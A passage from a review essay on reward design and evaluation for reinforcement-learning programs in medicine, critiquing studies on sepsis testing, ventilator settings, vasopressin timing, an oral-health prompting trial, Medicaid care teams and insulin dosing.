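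They nevertheless report 44% fewer white cell counts than the doctors ordered (12,358 against 22,172) and 27% fewer lactate tests. This is probably because they counted only the first test when the program recommended several between two of the doctors' orders. A policy that recommended a test every hour could exceed the doctors' total by at most one test per patient, so the reported reductions are weak evidence of how often the program would test in practice.

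Riachi and colleagues object to the SOFA part of the reward. Treatment changes organ function, whereas a blood test doesn't, and the program neither chooses the treatment nor has it in its description of the patient. Very ill patients get more tests and also keep high SOFA scores, so treatment and illness confound the apparent effect of testing. They describe the SOFA part as a penalty for rising scores, which would wrongly discourage testing the sickest patients. But in Cheng and colleagues' formula, ordering a test after a rise earns a reward, so the bias probably encourages testing instead. Patients who get many tests tend to deteriorate again and get more tests, and the program credits the first test with the later rewards.

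For each part of the reward, the team used weighted importance sampling to compare its policy with the doctors and with policies that ordered tests at random. The learned policy beat the doctors on every part for all four tests. Oddly, the random policies often beat the doctors too, as Riachi and colleagues noticed. Even a policy that ordered a test in 1% of hours supposedly gained more information than the doctors, who tested more often.

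They suspect that the model of the doctors' behaviour is the cause. Since most hours have no test, it may predict a low probability of testing for every patient. If doctors really test 30% of the time in some state and the model predicts 5%, a recorded test gets a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 under the 1% policy instead of 0.01/0.30 = 0.033, six times the correct weight. Another possible cause is the printed formula, whose weight for each hour covers all the decisions before that hour but not the decision in it. A policy that would almost never have ordered a doctor's informative test can therefore still get full credit for it. If the team's code follows the formula, scoring higher than the doctors is very weak evidence that a policy is better.

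### Judging a policy by its own reward

Cheng and colleagues also found that the tests their program recommended would have provided about twice as much information as the doctors' tests did (0.38 against 0.19 for lactate). But information was one of the four things the program was trained to maximise. A high score on the training reward can show that the algorithm worked, but it can't show that the reward was right. With the earlier bonus for stable patients, for example, even a perfectly accurate evaluation would give the highest score to keeping everyone in hospital.

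Scoring a policy on a different reward is better only if that reward is closer to what patients want. medR's fitness scores, for instance, partly measured whether the generated reward followed the prompt used to generate it. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that evaluation is largely inconsistent across studies and calls for a standard benchmark.

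Some teams look for a check outside the reward. *DeepEN* (2025), which concerns tube feeding in intensive care, tests whether patients with higher predicted returns die less often. A value function that fails this test is clearly wrong, but one that passes may only have learned to recognise very ill patients, who have low predicted returns and often die whatever the policy. The regression in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* tests the policy more directly, but it also showed an apparent benefit in departing from random doses.

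A better reward would not fix the problems with importance weights either. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out off-policy estimates, partly because a policy of withholding treatment can score well on them, a problem Gottesman and colleagues had also found.

### Scoring policies under other weightings

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) propose *cross off-policy evaluation* in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. Researchers train a policy under one weighting of the goals and then score it under others, on the view that a policy worth using should not depend on one exact choice of weights.

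They tested it on 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch covid-19 patients, averaging 12.8 days each. Every hour, the program chose the ventilator's oxygen percentage and its PEEP, the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath. The intermediate reward covered oxygenation and dead space, the part of each breath not involved in gas exchange. The final reward covered death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. They tried six weightings between the two rewards, with factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

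The team trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each. One always chose the setting with the highest Q-value, and the other could only move to a neighbouring setting, to prevent sudden changes. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under the weighting used to train them. When the team scored those under the other five weightings, 9,635 (56%) passed and 7,547 failed. Researchers who used only the training weighting to evaluate policies could easily have picked one of the failures.

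A policy can pass under all six weightings and still do worse than the doctors on the final reward, which covers the outcomes that matter most, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. Suppose the factor $w$ multiplies the final reward, and a policy gains 3 points over the doctors on the intermediate reward but loses 1 on the final one. Its advantage is $3 - w$, which is 2.75 at a factor of 0.25 and −5 at a factor of 8, so it fails. If it loses only 0.3 on the final reward, its advantage is still 0.6 at a factor of 8, so it passes. Reporting the two rewards separately would show this loss. The four middle weightings add little because the advantage is linear in $w$, so a policy that truly beats the doctors at 0.25 and at 8 also beats them everywhere in between.

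Cross-evaluation also does little to identify policies that score well by luck. The team compared 138,240 policies on the 30% of admissions kept for testing, or about 335, so many would look good by chance. Their estimator, MAGIC, combines importance sampling with a learned model, and the importance weights depend on the treatments but not on the reward. If a policy scores well because a few patients who happened to do well carry most of the importance weight, it will tend to score well under every weighting of the treatment goals. Only a test on new patients can show that the score was due to luck.

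One model scored in the top tenth, with positive results under every weighting, and its recommendations looked clinically reasonable. But when Roggeveen and colleagues plotted its Q-values, one combination of settings, a PEEP of 10–14 cmH₂O with 80–100% oxygen, had much lower values than the rest. A policy based on this model would rarely recommend that combination, and they say this bias could rule the model out for clinical use. An average over all patients can't reveal such a gap, so clinicians have to check the recommendations setting by setting, which takes a lot of their time.

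### Ventilator-free days

Whether a patient dies is a crude measure of how well doctors ventilated them, because it also depends on the underlying disease. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore built a reward around *ventilator-free days*, the days in the first month that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. They used records of 12,572 patients from three public databases, two American and one Swiss, and their program chose six ventilator settings every hour.

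The reward for each hour has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{range}} + w\,\frac{\text{ventilator-free days}}{\text{maximum days}} - 1$$

The first part is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within a safe range. Blood pressure and heart rate have a weight of 1 each, and the other five have a weight of 2 each. Three of those five measure oxygen in the blood, so oxygen makes up half of the total weight. With the −1, the program can't gain by keeping a patient on the ventilator just to collect points for safe measurements, as it could under several earlier rewards.

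The middle part brings the flaw back for some patients. Suppose all the measurements are in range, so the other two parts cancel, and the maximum is 30 days. If a patient comes off the ventilator after 2 days, the reward is $28/30$ of $w$ per hour for 48 hours. If the patient comes off after 8 days, it is only $22/30$ of $w$ per hour, but for 192 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about $36w$ and $63w$, so the policy is rewarded more for the longer ventilation. Yousuf and colleagues argue that the hourly reward avoids this problem because it falls to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum, but extra days lower the total only after about the eighth. The estimated return of the doctors' treatment was negative, so for the average patient the penalty for unsafe measurements seems to have outweighed the incentive to prolong ventilation. That incentive would mainly affect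 the most stable patients, who are the ones ready to come off.

The definition also implicitly sets a trade-off between death and time on the ventilator. Under the team's version, a patient who comes off the ventilator after 5 days and dies on day 10 has 5 ventilator-free days, the same number as a patient who survives after 25 days on the ventilator.

To test the reward, the team correlated Q-values with the share of measurements within safe ranges. The correlation was 0.37 with the new reward, −0.04 with a reward of ±100 for survival or death, and 0.04 with a reward that combined survival and safe ranges. Comparing the new reward with the survival-only reward is circular, because only the new one of the two included safe ranges. The comparison with the combined reward is fairer, but a final reward of 100 easily outweighs a range score of at most 1 per hour, and a smaller survival reward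 might have done better. On the main goal, less time on the ventilator, the three rewards hardly differed, with correlations of −0.33, −0.31 and −0.33.

A more useful check measured how closely each policy kept to the recorded treatments. The table gives each policy's estimated return and the average log-likelihood of its recommended settings under a model of the records. A lower log-likelihood means the settings are less typical of the records.

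| Policy | Estimated return | Closeness to the records |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −3.0 | −38.1 |
| FactoredCQL | −5.4 | −28.5 |
| HybridIQL | −6.9 | −0.4 |
| Doctors | −8.8 | – |

Of the three policies, those with higher scores depart further from what doctors did, and fitted Q-evaluation tends to overestimate such policies. HybridIQL has the lowest score, but the team considers it the one clinicians are most likely to accept. It seems the right choice, since its score is also the most credible. Closeness to the records doesn't make a setting safe, though, because the records include some unsafe settings.

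### Testing on digital twins

A simulator can show what would have happened with other settings, which patient records cannot. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ventilator policies on 98 *digital twins*, computer models of the heart and lungs with different starting conditions, calibrated with data from patients in Aachen. They trained a new algorithm, T-CQL, on American records of 11,585 patients. Its reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death after 90 days, plus small rewards, each weighted 0.5, for improvements in APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness, and in driving pressure, which can injure the lungs.

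In the twins, a policy had to keep blood oxygen and carbon dioxide within safe limits without exceeding a maximum airway pressure. The table compares these results with the scores from fitted Q-evaluation on the records.

| Policy | Score from records | Met all safety limits | Lowered driving pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
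| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

DeepVent, an earlier ventilation program, scored far above the doctors on the records but met the safety limits less often in the twins. BCQ also lost its lead on safety. These results are good evidence against relying on scores from records alone, at least for comparing policies that depart from the doctors' decisions in different ways.

The evidence for T-CQL itself is weaker. The percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins for T-CQL and 43 for the doctors, a difference of four simulated patients. The published margins of about one percentage point cover only variation between runs. With 98 twins, the uncertainty from the choice of patients is about five points for each policy. All the policies, including the doctors', failed to meet the limits in more than half of the twins, which may be due to the twins or the limits as much as to the treatment.

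Driving pressure has the same weakness as SOFA in sepsis, because two of the program's controls help set it directly. Part of the reward therefore reflects the chosen settings rather than the patient's response. The safety limits on blood gases help offset this because they are not part of the training reward. But the test covers only the immediate response of the heart and lungs, so it can't show whether fewer patients would die or leave hospital with lasting lung damage.

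### When to start vasopressin

The most extensive external validation comes from *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a study known as OVISS. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second drug that doctors can add when norepinephrine isn't raising blood pressure enough. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

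Its reward mixes death with short-term measures. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, lists the points.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

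The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same number of points for survival, 24, as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20). With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, about 23 to 21. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, similarly warn that repeated small rewards can outweigh the penalty for death. An hour in which everything improves earns 7 points, so three such hours outweigh the penalty.

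The overlapping time windows make this worse. If the program compares each hour's SOFA score with the score six hours later, a one-point fall counts in six consecutive hours and earns 18 points, nearly as much as avoiding a death. There is also no penalty for a rising score, so the program earns more points for a patient who gets worse and then better than for one who stays stable, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. Potentials would remove both effects.

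The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started it at lower doses of norepinephrine. The reward may have encouraged this, because trials have found that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, and a lower norepinephrine dose earns a point directly and can also lower the SOFA score. Starting vasopressin can therefore raise the reward even if survival stays the same.

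Two kinds of validation supported the rule. Weighted importance sampling estimated that it would score 31 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52) and higher on each part of the reward separately, a breakdown missing from Roggeveen and colleagues' totals. In the small Californian test group, the interval ran from −48 to 129. In the second validation, patients whose doctors acted as the rule recommended had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91), and the result was similar across the external databases.

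This evidence is stronger than most in the field, and it shows that the association isn't limited to a few Californian hospitals. It still can't establish that the rule saves lives, because the same hidden confounder could be present across the 227 hospitals. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. The team calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. Murray and colleagues add that randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), though those trials did not test this rule for timing.

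The association also depended on the team's choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, with a discount factor of 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11), or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The Bottom Line describes the last change as equal weights for everything except death, which, on the published points, would affect only the 3 points for SOFA. The benefit may still exist, but a doctor considering the rule would want to know why those 3 points matter so much. Murray and colleagues suggest the opposite test, a reward in which the small terms can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

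### Who should choose the weights

In most of these studies, researchers and clinicians chose the weights together. Clinicians are well placed to say which measurements predict recovery, but those measurements can go into a potential instead of being weighted as goals. This leaves far fewer weights to choose, and a mistake in the potential doesn't change the best policy. The patient should have the main say in how much risk of death to accept for a better chance of living without disability. Whoever runs the health system should decide how much public money to spend on a small benefit, as with the Spanish threshold.

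Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients could choose a reward together, depending on whether the patient puts survival or quality of life first. They also recommend cross-evaluation to find policies that suit a range of preferences. These aims can conflict, because a policy ideal for someone who cares only about survival may fail under other weightings, and cross-evaluation would then eliminate it before that patient could choose it. Cross-evaluation makes more sense when nobody knows the patient's wishes, as is common with unconscious patients.

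Few patients could say whether survival should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.7. It is easier to show them each policy's likely outcomes, as in the table of policies A to D, and let them choose. Recent methods make this more practical because one program can cover many weightings. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared three such methods on MIMIC-IV and found them promising for letting doctors adjust treatment without retraining.

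The records limit this approach. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose policy also takes the weights as an input, names insufficient data coverage as a main difficulty, because having several goals exponentially enlarges the space the data must cover. If doctors nearly always put survival first, their records contain few examples of treatment for a patient who would rather avoid a long time on a ventilator. The program will still produce a policy for that patient, but the outcomes it predicts for that policy will be the least reliable on the list.

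## Rewards for systems that learn while treating patients

Some medical programs learn by trying actions on patients, mostly where a wrong action does little harm. An unnecessary reminder from an app, for example, wastes only a few seconds of someone's attention. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list trials of such programs for physical activity, weight loss, taking medicines, chronic pain, cannabis use and smoking.

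Learning during care puts different demands on the reward. It has to arrive within hours or days, or the program can't use it before the patient leaves the trial. It also has to be informative despite noise, because each patient contributes few decisions. Finally, researchers have to finish designing the reward, including any trial and error with its constants, before the first patient joins. The US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register their treatment beforehand, and changing the reward halfway through would make it unclear exactly which treatment the trial had tested.

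### Why brushing time was a poor reward

Oralytics combines an electronic toothbrush with an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, its program decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on earlier brushing. The team wants to improve brushing quality, $Q$, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110.

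This outcome arrives quickly, but it is very noisy. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that in an earlier study of 31 people, 53% of sessions had no brushing. Brushing quality averaged 63 seconds, with a standard deviation of 75. Each Oralytics participant would provide only 140 decisions over 70 days, which the team considered too few to learn how a prompt affects someone's later behaviour. They therefore chose a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that optimises only the reward right after each action, as if the discount factor were zero.

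A bandit rewarded with $Q$ alone would send too many prompts. The team assumes that a prompt can't make the next brushing worse, so sending one would nearly always look worthwhile. But people get tired of messages and stop responding, and the bandit ignores this later loss. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), Trella, Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a cost, so the reward becomes $R = Q - C$. The cost applies only when the program sends a prompt, and it depends on weighted averages over roughly the past week. With the weights used in the trial, it is as follows, in seconds of brushing:

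| Share of recent decisions with a prompt | Recent brushing quality up to 111 | Recent brushing quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 0 | 80 |
| Above 80% | 40 | 120 |

People who already brush well reach the first threshold sooner because the team expected them to find prompts annoying sooner.

### A cost that changes the best policy on purpose

A program that took later brushing into account would send a prompt only if the immediate gain exceeded the future loss:

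$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{send}] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{don't}] \;>\; \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid \text{don't}] - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid \text{send}]\big)$$

A bandit treats the right side as zero, and the cost replaces that zero with a guess. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing tonight but makes later prompts less effective, which reduces brushing by 15 seconds over the following week. The bandit would send this prompt if there were no cost, but not if the cost were 15.

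The cost is not potential-based, because it affects whether the bandit sends a prompt. A potential-based term couldn't, since with a discount factor of zero $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is just $-\Phi(s)$, which is the same whether or not the program sends one. The team intends the cost to have this effect, which moves the bandit away from the policy that is best for the next brushing and towards the one that is best for the whole 70 days.

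An ideal cost would still have the same effect as an ideal potential. If a designer set $\Phi = V^*$ and used the long-term discount factor in the shaping term, the bandit's comparison between sending and not sending a prompt would shift by exactly the amount on the right side of the inequality. But a badly chosen cost stays in the reward, whereas a badly chosen potential cancels out for a program that optimizes over the whole course of events. Adding the cost to such a program's reward would also count the burden of prompts twice.

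### Tuning the cost in simulation

The team first tuned the two weights on simulated users built from the brushing records of 13 people. Those people had never received messages, so the researchers had to invent the effect of a message and how it wears off. After too many messages, a simulated user's response fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous strength. It recovered after a week if the program had sent fewer messages. The team ran 100 simulated trials for each pair of weights and compared brushing quality for the average user and for users at the 25th percentile. Scoring brushing quality itself avoids judging a policy by its own reward. Leaving out the cost gave the worst result in every comparison, and the team chose 100 for both weights.

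That result was partly built into the simulation, because simulated users became less responsive under the same two conditions that triggered the cost. Real users might tire of messages sooner, later or not at all.

For the final version, Trella and colleagues used data from 31 people and 12 simulated settings, which varied the strength of the prompts, how much users tired of them, and whether brushing habits changed during the study. They also had a pilot with nine participants, in which people who had recently received more prompts brushed longer. This suggested that no penalty for prompting was needed. But the pilot data also suggested that prompts made brushing worse, which the team considered nonsensical, so they didn't fully trust either finding. They compromised by cutting the weights from 100 and 100 to 80 and 40, which still did well in simulation. Within each setting, average brushing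 differed by only about one to three seconds between the best and worst weights, so the simulations gave limited guidance and the final choice was still a judgement, though a well-documented one.

### What the Oralytics trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, 72 of whom had usable data. The program pooled everyone's data and updated its estimates weekly. It kept the probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80% so that researchers could later compare decisions with and without a prompt. When the software failed, backup rules agreed in advance applied. On four days, for example, the service was down for 23 or 24 participants, and their phones used the last schedule of prompts they had received.

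To check whether the program had learned anything, Trella and colleagues examined 16 situations. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts had no benefit in that situation, then compared the results with the estimates from the real trial. The program had learned that prompts were worthwhile in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts were not worthwhile in the morning for people who had been brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Prompts also appeared to help in the morning for poor brushers who had received more of them, but the same pattern showed up in the simulations with no benefit, so it was probably due to chance.

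These estimates concern the reward after subtracting the cost, so a prompt that isn't "worthwhile" may still improve brushing. But the cost rarely applied. The upper quartile for recent prompts was 45%, below the 50% needed for any cost, so the cost could have applied to at most a quarter of decisions. The actual share was probably much smaller, because between 50% and 80% the cost also required a recent brushing quality above 111, and the upper quartile for that was 100. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether 80 and 40 were good weights.

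Timing was a bigger problem. The app scheduled prompts using the brushing times that participants gave at the start. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the person had brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and brushing. If a timely prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing and half of all prompts come too late, the average gain in the program's data is only 5 seconds, which no choice of cost weights could fix.

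According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the trial's main analysis uses brushing quality, not the reward. This is sensible because a badly chosen reward can then make the treatment worse but can't make the trial look like a success. Results of that analysis do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes a single group of participants who are randomly assigned at each time point to get a prompt or not. With this design, researchers can test whether prompts improve the next brushing, but not whether the learning or the cost term helped, because every participant had the same algorithm.

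A randomised trial of the app is now under way. The registry copy in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists 230 adults, who receive standard instructions with or without the app for 19 weeks, and an expected completion date of September 2027. Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* describes reinforcement learning that adjusts the timing, frequency and content of prompts. But Gullapalli and colleagues, who are running the system, report that it sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50% and adapts only the timing, based on predictions of when the person will brush. If so, the new trial does not test the reward with the cost term. Among the first 20 participants to finish, brushing followed within three hours of the scheduled time in 58.8% of periods, compared with 48.8% for the times people had given themselves. This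 improvement in timing doesn't show that anyone brushed better.

### Preventing emergency visits among Medicaid patients

Some members of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, have care teams that help with medical and social problems. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, trained a program to recommend a team's next step from nine options, such as housing assistance, mental health support or watchful waiting. A poor recommendation here is usually less dangerous than a wrong vasopressor dose, but the program still learned only from the records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington.

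The reward has several hand-picked parts, and the article's main text does not give their weights:

- a penalty for an emergency department visit or hospital admission
- a reward proportional to any fall in the patient's risk score
- a bonus for avoiding an emergency visit or admission, scaled by the patient's risk beforehand
- a bonus for an intervention that matches the patient's main area of need
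- a penalty for unsafe choices, along with a rule that blocks some of them

The reward for a falling risk score could serve as potential-based shaping if the designers added the discount factor and set the final potential to zero. The two bonuses are harder to justify. If the team updates the risk score at every step, the program earns larger bonuses for a patient who stays at high risk without an emergency than for one whose risk has fallen. The matching bonus rewards the program for agreeing with its designers, whether or not the patient benefits.

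Basu and colleagues used SARSA, an algorithm that moves each Q-value towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the next action in the records rather than the one with the highest Q-value. The team presents SARSA as a safeguard against drastic departures from current practice. However, their program then picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its recommendations can still differ greatly from what care teams do. It recommended substance use support in 26% of cases, compared with less than 0.1% for the care teams, and mental health support in 4%, compared with 34%.

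The researchers attribute this to the program recognising substance use behind symptoms of anxiety and depression. That may be true for some patients, but the records contain almost no examples of the treatment it favoured, much as with the AI Clinician's six survivors. Based on their chart review, the researchers also credit the program with connecting poor housing to breathing problems and food shortages to diabetes. But overall, it recommended housing and food assistance less often than the care teams did (3% against 10% for housing, 1% against 9% for food).

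Under the program's policy, 46% of patients would have an emergency visit or admission, compared with 58% under usual care, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 21.8). A neural network that models how patients respond to interventions predicted these figures for held-out records. A second statistical method gave a similar difference of 11.2 points, which the team takes as a sign that hidden confounding is unlikely to matter much. But that method can compensate only for an error in one of its two models, not for information missing from both. The researchers did not test the policy prospectively, and they call for a randomised trial.

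### Insulin dosing in hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, did not let their program experiment on patients, because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm. They trained one model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients to predict how blood sugar responds to treatment. A second model then learned doses by practising on the first and imitating doctors. The reward depends on the patient's predicted blood sugar state, and higher total rewards correlated with more readings in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (0.80 on internal test data). Blood sugar suits this approach because it responds within hours and is close to what doctors want to control. But a reward based on it leaves out concerns such as cost, which rose in the glucose simulator as larger networks lowered the risk score.

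The team then tested the program on 16 hospital patients. Average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. This is encouraging evidence of short-term safety. But the trial had no control group, and doctors would have adjusted these patients' insulin anyway, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the program.

A larger randomised trial compared a different insulin program with senior endocrinologists over five days. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that blood sugar was in range 76.4% of the time with the program and 73.6% with the doctors. The difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0) showed that the program was not meaningfully worse. The review describes the program as driven by machine learning, so it may or may not have learned from a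 reward.

The sepsis and ventilation studies in earlier sections tested their policies on records or simulated patients. Other intensive care policies may have been tested in prospective trials, but a convincing trial would have to be large. If a sepsis policy lowered mortality from 15% to 13%, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
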